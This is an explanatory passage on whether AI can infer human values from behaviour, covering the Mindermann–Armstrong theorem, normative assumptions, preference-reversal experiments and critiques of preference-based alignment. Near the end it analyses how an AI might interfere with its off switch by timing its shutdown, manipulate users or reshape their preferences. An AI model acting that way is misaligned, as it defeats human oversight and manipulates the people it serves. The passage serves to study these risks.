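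Start with the shortest program for any pair that fits Ruth's policy. Adding an instruction to run the planner on the reward function gives a program for the policy itself. A few more lines turn that into a degenerate pair. For the greedy pair, the rewards come from "return 1 if this is what the policy does, and 0 otherwise", and the planner is a short loop that finds the largest number. If c is the length of the added lines, then

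K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(simplest compatible pair) + c,

where K is the complexity. Reversing the signs takes two short instructions, so (p, R) and (−p, −R) also differ in complexity by at most c.

The proof of this part assumes that the programming language can express these operations briefly. A contrived language could represent the sensible account of Ruth with the single symbol 0 and require enormous programs for the other accounts. Computer scientists have no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but ordinary languages easily meet the condition.

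A different measure of simplicity doesn't obviously do better. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones would count against the greedy planner, which has to consult Ruth's policy once for every available action. But the indifferent pair runs as fast as the policy itself, and a planner that can read the reward program can take a shortcut. Requiring only the rewards to be simple favours the indifferent pair, whose rewards are all zero, while requiring only the planner to be simple favours the greedy one. Machine learning researchers usually encourage simplicity through other methods, known as regularisation, and Shah regarded the theorem as suggestive evidence that those would fail too.

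The theorem leaves open whether the sensible pair is also close to the minimum complexity. If it is the simplest pair, the razor might still select it. Under the usual form of this prior, each additional bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so a degenerate pair that needed just 10 more bits would start out about 1,000 times less likely. This wouldn't make the reversed pair less likely, because a program that picks the lowest number is no longer than one that picks the highest. To show that the razor favours the degenerate pairs, Mindermann and Armstrong needed the further claim that any sensible pair is considerably more complex than the simplest one. They conjectured this and argued for it informally.

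One argument is that a sensible account has to specify a lot of detail. In an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible planner has to include the size of this effect for every kind of purchase, and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Another is that people disagree about what is rational, so anyone who writes down a sensible pair must choose between their judgements. The Allais paradox is an example. It consists of two choices:

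- $1 million for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing;
- an 11% chance of $1 million, or a 10% chance of $5 million.

Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. No utility function u allows both, because the first requires 0.11·u($1m) to be greater than 0.10·u($5m) + 0.01·u(nothing) and the second requires it to be smaller. An observer could conclude that these people have made an error, or that they care about certainty for its own sake. As Mindermann and Armstrong report, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about which behaviour was rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. The order of survey questions can also change what people say about their own values. In 1984 Joan Miller found that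 Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

Mindermann and Armstrong pointed out that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple theory of human rationality and haven't found one.

These are good reasons to think that a sensible account of Ruth would be long, but weaker reasons to think that it would be longer than necessary, which the conjecture requires. Ruth's behaviour is itself extremely complicated. If her brain really worked by combining a set of wants with rules for acting on them, a description of those wants and rules could be the shortest way to generate her behaviour, however long it was. The search for simple laws of physics is also unfinished, and few physicists take this as evidence against Occam's razor.

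Armstrong later argued more briefly, in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than the person's full policy, so an observer who has only the policy must get the rest from somewhere else. This argument assumes that no short program can calculate the biases from the policy. Nobody has found such a program or proved that none exists. The conjecture seems likely to be true, since there is no evolutionary reason for brains to have a separate planner and reward function.

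The comparison with physics also fails when rival theories make exactly the same predictions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* considers such a rival to general relativity. No evidence could change the odds between the two theories, but this does no harm, because anyone who wants a prediction can use either. The choice between the rows of the table does matter to Ruth's helper, because what the helper should buy her depends on which row is right, even though every row predicts the same behaviour.

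### Hume and normative assumptions

Mindermann and Armstrong described their result as an instance of a problem raised by David Hume, who argued in the eighteenth century that premises only about what is cannot establish what ought to be. Here Ruth's behaviour is the "is" and her reward function is the "ought". Inferring her reward function from her behaviour requires assumptions about what counts as a value or an error, which Mindermann and Armstrong called normative assumptions. Observation alone cannot supply them.

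The comparison with Hume's gap fits some cases better than others. Whether Ruth's finger slipped is a matter of fact, even if no record of her behaviour could settle it. The theorem shows that facts about behaviour are not enough, but it leaves open whether other facts would be, whereas no facts of any kind would close Hume's gap. Hume's gap does seem to apply to Ruth's temptation, because an observer could know exactly how hunger affects her and still have to decide whether what she wants when hungry or what she wants on Sunday should take priority.

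Normative assumptions also determine what counts as manipulation. Suppose an advertisement leads Ruth to buy crisps. Her behaviour is compatible with her being perfectly rational and the advertisement having given her a new want, but also with her still wanting nuts and the advertisement having stopped her from acting on that want. Mindermann and Armstrong proposed that a machine overrides someone's reward function when it puts them in a situation where their own behaviour has high regret, as measured by that function. They noticed the unwelcome consequence that if people are less than fully rational, a machine that maximised their reward function would take control away from them.

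### Restricting the planners

The most direct reply to the theorem is to assume something about how people make mistakes. Evans and colleagues allowed for temptation and false beliefs, and Shah and colleagues started from a nearly optimal planner. The theorem does not apply under such assumptions, but they may misdescribe how people actually make mistakes.

A few very safe assumptions might be enough to separate values from errors. In the comments on Armstrong's argument, one reader described picking up a knife in the kitchen that morning and making a sandwich without stabbing anyone. Under the reversed account of their values, stabbing was the better option, so this single example seems to refute that account. Another reader suggested requiring that people get what they want considerably more often than they would by acting at random.

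Armstrong agreed that it is easy to rule out any particular bad account. But many others would remain, some of them simpler than the right one, and he thought that anyone who tried to exclude them all would end up writing out the right answer by hand. Shah considered the possibility that people's actions make a terrible future more likely than random actions would. An AI that assumed people do better than chance would then conclude that they wanted that future.

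Ruth is a small example of this. If she orders nuts once on Sunday and buys crisps on five weekdays, the sensible account, in which she wants nuts, implies that she gets what she wants one time in six, whereas tossing a coin would get it three times in six on average. A rule that she must do better than chance would therefore exclude the sensible account and keep the one in which she likes crisps. Someone could apply the rule to her life as a whole, where she surely does better than chance, but it would then not exclude any account of her snack choices.

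Limiting the number of errors may not be enough either. Everitt and colleagues studied agents that know that only a few states can give a false reward, in environments where high rewards are common and the agent can reach any state. An agent that treats the observed reward purely as evidence about the true reward can still do almost as badly as possible, because it settles in the state that looks best, which may be one with a false reward. With 100 states whose rewards might be false, its average regret can approach 0.99 per step out of a maximum of 1. They concluded that the agent needs evidence about a state from outside that state, such as a person's actions elsewhere, stories, or a careful evaluation made at another time.

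### Listening to what people say

On Sunday, away from the vending machine, Ruth might say that she wishes she could stop eating crisps. Christiano's table and the policy in the theorem already include everything she would say, so this gives the helper no extra evidence. The indifferent Ruth says it as mechanically as she buys the crisps. The reversed Ruth hates nuts and wants people to know, but she fails to tell them, just as she fails to avoid nuts.

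Speech helps once the observer assumes that people mostly mean what they say. Shah suggested building in the assumption that speech and action should usually support the same conclusions, along with rules for cases where they don't. He was optimistic about this but knew of no work that had tried to resolve conflicts between the two. Ruth's speech and actions conflict every weekday, so any inference about her values would depend mostly on those rules.

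One reader of Shah's series proposed that an AI should first ask people how they would like to live while they work out their values, and then learn their values only from people living that way. Shah replied that this is a model of mistakes in which people may be wrong about everything except how they want their lives to go. He thought it was better than most such models but could still be false. For example, people might say they want no AI to influence their values when they would be better off hearing its arguments. The reader agreed that he was probably mistaken about how he wanted his own life to go.

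### Looking inside the brain

The theorem concerns behaviour, so evidence about how the brain produces behaviour could still separate values from errors. *Learning human preferences* distinguishes black-box knowledge, a complete map of an agent's inputs and outputs, from white-box knowledge of the mechanism inside.

Mindermann and Armstrong illustrated the difference with a game of poker. Alice's hand is so strong that Bob can beat her only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting confidently. Instead of folding, Alice calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare hands. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he will. Her reward functions in the two cases are exact opposites, but she takes the same action.

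If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read her code. One version of the program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below a half. The code would show the observer which version Alice is, as long as the variable labelled "chance of winning" does represent that chance. A programmer chooses such labels, but brains have none, so a neuroscientist would have to work out what each pattern of activity represents.

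Even complete knowledge of how an agent works can leave its values unclear. Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes an agent programmed only to keep pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then to keep pressing a second button. The agent may value pressing the first button, which would make the switch like coercive brain surgery, or it may value pressing the second and be freed from a constraint by the switch, or the switch may change what it enjoys. Nothing in the program favours any of these descriptions over the others. Human brains have far more structure than this agent, including the planning and habit systems that interested Muehlhauser and Helm, so they provide more evidence, but an observer would still need a reason to count one system's output as the person's values.

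### The assumptions people share

People infer each other's wishes all the time, and they often agree on what they are. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so Mindermann and Armstrong concluded that people must share some normative assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. Davidson's principle of charity is an assumption of this kind. If programmers could identify the shared assumptions, they could give them to a machine.

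Nobody knows exactly what assumptions people use to infer each other's values from behaviour. One reader of *Future directions for ambitious value learning* suggested that people understand others by simulating them on a very similar brain, which would explain why they have more trouble understanding people whose brains work unusually. Shah offered some candidate assumptions, such as that regret is a bad sign, or that lying about values resembles lying about facts.

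Another reader compared a business owner who tries to maximise profit with one who tries to minimise it but does everything backwards. The difference matters when someone competent offers to help, because a helper who believed the second description would try to lose the owner's money. The reader expected no relevant difference between the two owners and so doubted that there was anything to explain, which is fair if we consider only the owners themselves.

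The evidence that people disagree about rationality suggests that shared assumptions would let a machine rule out absurd accounts of a person's behaviour, but would leave unresolved many of the disputes people already have about each other. Almost everyone would reject the bottom four rows of Ruth's table as descriptions of a tempted woman, and would agree that the reader with the knife wanted a sandwich. But people disagree about the Allais choices, and they would probably disagree about whether Ruth's crisps are a lapse or a pleasure she is entitled to.

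In 2019 Armstrong published a research agenda for deliberately building in the assumptions. He proposed to identify preferences with the comparisons people make when they imagine two situations that differ in one respect and judge one to be better. "I wish I were rich rather than poor" expresses one such partial preference. Since these comparisons are part of a person's thinking, the theorem about behaviour doesn't apply to them. Armstrong acknowledged that calling them preferences is itself a normative assumption, which people would be choosing to make.

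Most of these comparisons never come to mind unprompted, so the AI would work out how the person would answer short hypothetical questions that don't put them in an unusual state of mind. It would then weight each partial preference and combine them. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* describes this procedure as starting with people's preferences about their preferences, working downwards, and ending with a utility function over whole histories of the world. If Ruth wishes she didn't crave crisps, that wish would reduce the weight of the craving. The procedure would similarly remove the effect of false beliefs. If someone wants to date a particular person only because they expect it to make them happy, the AI would treat happiness as the preference and steer them elsewhere if that expectation was wrong.

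The agenda depends on finding these comparisons in the brain and working out what they refer to. Alice's code did not present this difficulty because it had labels. Armstrong aimed for an adequate result, not an elegant one, and put the chance that this route could lead to safe AI at a little over 10%.

Armstrong has since given another reason to look for preferences directly instead of modelling people's errors first. In *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases* (2022), he summarised work with Rebecca Gorman, in which they concluded that AIs at every level of power and alignment should learn preferences rather than biases. An AI that has learned exactly when Ruth gives in to crisps could use that knowledge to sell her more of them.

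## Whether people have stable values to infer

The advice that AIs should learn preferences instead of biases makes sense only if people have preferences to learn. Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem shows that behaviour cannot single out one set of values, but not whether people have stable values. Ruth's purchases might come from hunger, habit and the layout of the vending machine rather than from fixed values that an observer could infer.

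### The blue-minimising robot

Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011), an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a robot with a camera and a laser. The robot moves forward, scans the scene, and fires at any area that is blue enough to pass a threshold. Someone who watched it destroy blue objects would naturally conclude that it wants to reduce the amount of blue in the world.

If the robot enters a room where a grey projector casts a hologram of a blue object, it fires at the hologram, to no effect, and ignores the projector. If someone fits it with a lens that makes yellow things look blue, the robot doesn't resist, and afterwards it shoots yellow things. Alexander imagines adding a module with human-level intelligence that understands holograms and lenses. The module might be horrified at the robot's behaviour, but the program that fires the laser takes no input from the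 module.

The argument that people may resemble this robot goes as follows:

- In ordinary surroundings, the robot acts as if its goal were to reduce blue.
- In unusual surroundings, it fails at that goal, and knowing more doesn't help it.
- Its program contains a rule for when to fire and no goal. An observer could add exceptions for holograms and lenses to the supposed goal, but would only be fitting a curve to the robot's behaviour.
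- The robot is therefore not maximising or minimising anything. If anyone had a goal, it was the people who built it.
- Human behaviour may also come from rules that respond to how things appear. If so, a person's goals are likewise only an observer's summary.

In *Do Humans Want Things* (2011), Muehlhauser offered evidence for the last step from an experiment by Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group could save 200 people for certain or take a one-third chance of saving everyone, and 72% chose the certain option. The other group chose between 400 people dying for certain and a one-third chance that nobody would die. Only 22% chose the certain option, although its outcome was the same as in the first group.

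Muehlhauser also drew on neuroscience. A pair of blue jeans sends about a million times more light to the eye in sunshine than indoors, yet looks the same, because the retina signals differences from the surrounding light and discards the absolute level. Neurons in some of the brain areas that encode value also respond relative to a reference point. He asked in what sense people could want an objective state of affairs, and compared this to asking what the robot wants.

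The framing experiment is the stronger evidence, as Muehlhauser agreed when readers objected. One reader pointed out that discarding the brightness of the sun lets people see what matters. Another said he could easily care about his bank balance although no nerve connects him to the bank. Muehlhauser replied that the neurons limit how the brain could represent values, a weaker claim than his title suggests. He later looked for those values in the brain's planning system.

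A reader of Alexander's essay objected more generally that people can say what they want and the robot can't. Someone answered that a robot could give a thoughtful speech about its values and then go back to shooting blue things. The important difference, then, is whether the part that understands can change what the body does, and in people it often can. If Ruth learns that the slot for nuts is jammed, she will go to a shop, whereas the robot would keep pressing the button. The second step of the argument is therefore false of much human behaviour, but it may be true of cases like the disease experiment, where people know all the relevant facts and the wording still determines what they choose.

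### Opposite rankings of the same two bets

The two groups in the disease experiment contained different people. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, got the same people to rank the same options in opposite ways. One pair of bets was:

- a safe bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1;
- a long shot, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

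The bets pay almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. Participants chose between the bets in each pair and later priced each one separately. Anyone with a settled preference should put the higher price on the bet they chose. The last two columns show how often people did the opposite.

| Participants | Stakes | Price requested | Reversals after choosing the safe bet | Reversals after choosing the long shot |
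|---|---|---|---|---|
| 173 | Imaginary | Lowest selling price | 83% | 6% |
| 66 | Imaginary | Highest buying price | 51% | 27% |
| 14 | Real | Lowest selling price | 56% | 11% |

Carelessness would not explain why so many more reversals went one way. In the largest experiment, 127 of the 173 participants priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safe bet, and they reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed them. The 14 people who played for real money made each choice three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the final one. To discourage bluffing, the experimenter compared each selling price with a random offer. If the offer was at least as high as their price, participants sold the bet for the offered amount. Otherwise they played the bet. They therefore did best by naming exactly what the bet was worth to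 them.

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards by too little, while people choosing between bets have no such starting point. The buying experiment, which used 49 pairs of bets, supports this. People chose the safe bet more often when the long shot had the larger possible loss, but the size of the loss had no such effect on their prices. The size of the possible win affected their prices but not their choices.

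The economists David Grether and Charles Plott doubted that preference reversals mattered for economics. They wrote that the experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) were "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They tested explanations an economist might give, such as weak incentives and confusion about the task, but the reversals persisted. Among people who had chosen the safe bet, the reversal rate rose from 56% to 70% when the money was real, although the apparent effect of incentives may depend on how researchers count reversals.

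In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found that casino patrons in Las Vegas also reversed their preferences. Collins and James (2015) report that the effect persisted under Grether and Plott's variations, but that James Cox and Grether made it less common in 1996.

People may still prefer one bet to the other despite these results. In *The causes of preference reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) concluded that the reversals occur mainly because people price long shots too high, so that their prices rank the bets differently from their choices, rather than because people rank options in a circle. An observer could therefore discard the prices and rely on the choices, but would still have to decide which description of the options to trust, because the disease experiment shows that choices also depend on how the options are described.

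### Prices that start from an arbitrary number

The experiment with social security numbers, which Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec published in 2003, raises a different doubt. They showed 55 students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. The students wrote down whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay for each, knowing that they might have to buy something at that price. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth.

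The prices were nevertheless orderly. Almost everyone offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for the better of two wines. An observer who saw only one student's prices would find nothing wrong with them, and could fit a utility function to them without knowing that an irrelevant number had influenced them.

Anchors probably do influence what people will pay, but later experiments suggest that the effect is usually smaller than the threefold difference for the keyboard. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the procedure in 2012 and found very weak effects on the prices of common goods and none on the prices of lotteries. A 2021 meta-analysis by Lunzheng Li, Maniadis and Constantine Sedikides found a moderate effect on average. The preference reversals have held up better.

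### Do people construct their preferences or discover them?

Many psychologists concluded that people often have no ranking in mind until somebody asks for one, and that they then construct it from whatever the question draws their attention to, such as the size of a prize or the number of deaths. On this view, asking Ruth for a price and asking her to choose do not measure the same thing, so better instruments would not make her answers agree.

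Plott later argued that people discover their preferences through practice and feedback, and there is some evidence for this. In some experiments with repetition and feedback, the remaining preference reversals were equally common in both directions, as random mistakes would be. John List found in 2003 that experienced traders of sports memorabilia were much less prone than novices to overvalue an item merely because they owned it.

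But answers that become stable with practice may still not reflect people's preferences. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Sugden ran repeated auctions and found that people's bids moved towards the prices they had seen in earlier rounds. If Ruth's colleagues all agreed after a few rounds on what a packet of nuts is worth, they might have discovered their preferences or just copied each other.

Both views may be right about different choices. Ruth has eaten crisps and nuts hundreds of times, so she has had plenty of chances to learn which she enjoys, but she will choose a career only once or twice. Even constructed preferences are not arbitrary, since almost everyone would take $16 over $4 however an experimenter asked. An AI that learned only everyday preferences could therefore rely on many of them, while the ambitious value learner that Christiano described would need answers to the questions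 people have had the least practice with.

### Values as concepts that people have feelings about

In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) complained that proposals for value learning had never satisfactorily defined human values. His main objection to defining them as preferences was that decision theory treats a preference as a black box and so omits the reasons for it. He thought inconsistent choices were a far less serious problem.

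In one of Sotala's examples, children are shown two trays of sweets and know they will get the one they don't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five sweets and get the tray with two. An observer who inferred their preferences from their choices would conclude that they want fewer sweets. Sotala also cited evidence that wanting and liking depend on different brain processes, so a person can crave what they don't enjoy.

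A black box also gives no guidance when the world changes. American law once gave landowners unlimited control of the air above their land. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. The change made sense because landowners lost little and everyone gained a new way to travel. Someone who knew that people preferred unlimited ownership, but not why, could not have worked out that the law should change.

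Sotala's alternative uses the distinction in reinforcement learning between an immediate reward and the value of a state, which includes later rewards. He proposed that human values are concepts that group situations in which a person has received rewards, and that the brain records the value of these concepts at least partly as positive or negative feelings about them. Someone who was attacked in a street may come to dread the street, and someone afraid of snakes may begin to avoid zoos, then invitations that might lead to a zoo. Reinforcement learning systems similarly spread value from a state back to the states that precede it.

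A machine using this definition would find out what a person finds rewarding, map their concepts and feelings, and use the map to predict how they would judge new situations. It would judge its own plans the same way, so it would not rewire a person's brain if the idea horrified them. If Ruth craves crisps but doesn't enjoy them, the machine would follow her Sunday order rather than her craving. If she enjoys them but dislikes the thought of being someone who eats them, it would find two conflicting values.

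Sotala suggested the machine could predict how someone would resolve such conflicts after thinking about them. But he noticed that the result might depend on the order in which the person considered the conflicts, because rejecting an intuition in one case can weaken it in the next. A person might then have no single set of final values. He was willing to let the machine nudge people towards whichever set was easiest to satisfy, provided that they approved of being nudged, judging by their present values.

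The definition would be undermined if people's feelings about a concept didn't predict what they pursue or endorse. Sotala acknowledged that it would not have predicted the finding that less emotional people tend to make more utilitarian judgements in moral dilemmas. He also admitted that he had relied on intuition in ranking liking above wanting, that the brain may contain several learning systems, and that his account did not fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires. The definition was not yet specific enough to make new predictions, so it was more a research proposal than a tested theory.

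### Two careers and a small pay rise

Even someone with stable values and clear feelings may be unable to rank two options. The philosopher Joseph Raz discussed the choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Suppose Maya could succeed at either and, after long thought, prefers neither. If she still has no preference when the legal career is made slightly better, say by a small raise in salary, then she was not indifferent, because indifference would have led her to prefer the improved option.

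Call the legal career L, the musical one M, and the legal career with a slightly higher salary L⁺. Maya prefers L⁺ to L, since it is the same job with more money. If she had been indifferent between L and M, the rise would settle the matter and she would choose law. But it doesn't, and she still prefers neither L⁺ nor M. A utility function u would have to satisfy

u(L) = u(M), u(L⁺) = u(M) and u(L⁺) > u(L),

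which is impossible.

Two utility functions can represent her preferences if we say that she prefers one option to another only when both functions agree:

| Option | Utility if security matters more | Utility if music matters more |
|---|---|---|
| L | 10 | 5 |
| L⁺ | 11 | 6 |
| M | 7 | 9 |

Both columns put L⁺ above L, but they disagree about whether M is better than either.

An observer who assumes noisy rationality would reach contradictory conclusions about people like Maya. If they choose law half the time both before and after the pay rise, the Boltzmann formula implies that the rise is worth nothing to them. Yet they would all take the higher salary for the same job, which implies that the rise is worth a great deal compared with the noise in their choices.

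Raz thought that options like these cannot be compared in value. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that they can, and that they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. She also thinks that people can give themselves a reason to take one option by committing to it. In that case, an observer would be wrong to infer from Maya's decision to study the clarinet that she already preferred it.

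A sceptic could say that one career is better for Maya and she just doesn't know which. Her hesitation would look the same if the careers were incomparable, but she would need different help. In the first case a helper should find the information she lacks, but in the second there may be none left to find.

Another objection is that a person with gaps in their preferences can end up worse off through a series of trades. Maya might give up L⁺ for M, since she doesn't think M is worse, and then give up M for L. She has lost the pay rise for nothing. The standard answer is that she can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down.

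### The case against preference as the target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton combine these doubts into an argument against an approach they call preferentist. The approach consists of four claims: people approximately maximise a utility function, rational agents maximise expected utility, an AI serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and an AI serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

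Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mainly argue that preferences come from values and reasons, so preferences are evidence about what people care about but should not be what an AI aims at. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by several standards, such as health, enjoyment and courtesy, then weighs these against each other if they can, and finally decides. In Maya's case the weighing yields no ranking, so the model leaves her options unranked. For narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost, they accept that a reward function may be good enough.

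They propose that a general-purpose AI should aim to meet the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate. Such an assistant would help Maya understand both careers without pretending to know which is better. They argue that developers already do something similar. Companies that pay people to rate a chatbot's answers usually ask which answer is more helpful or less harmful, so the ratings measure how well an answer meets a standard rather than what the raters want for themselves.

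This avoids asking an AI to maximise a ranking that may not exist, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that an assistant must still learn each user's preferences. They hope to make this easier by assuming that people use their limited time and thought sensibly, and by giving more weight to decisions made after longer deliberation. That weighting is a normative assumption, and it would favour Ruth's Sunday order if she thinks harder on Sundays.

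The paper also suggests using preference gaps to make AIs safer. An AI that ranks outcomes within each task, but has no preference between being given one task and another, should have no reason to manipulate its users into giving it easier ones. Likewise, an AI with no preference between staying on and being switched off should have no reason to interfere with its off switch. One objection is that it may still have a reason to interfere, because it could improve its results by choosing when to be switched off. Suppose its prospects are good 90% of the time and bad 10% of the time. If it switched itself off at random half the time, it would do well in 45% of cases and badly in 5%. If it instead always switched off when its prospects were bad, and about 44% of the time when they were good, it would still be off half the time, but would do well in the other 50% of cases.

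Much of the response has been favourable. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) also rejects preference matching. Li's *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (2026) reports that philosophers increasingly doubt that aligning an AI with preferences aligns it with values. Practice has changed less. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) found that most of the 94 value-alignment papers it examined did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a substitute.

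Soares had warned that a system might change its operator's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people construct their preferences partly by interacting with AI, so we cannot tell from a measure of satisfied preferences whether an AI respects Ruth's judgement or gradually teaches her to want whatever it provides.
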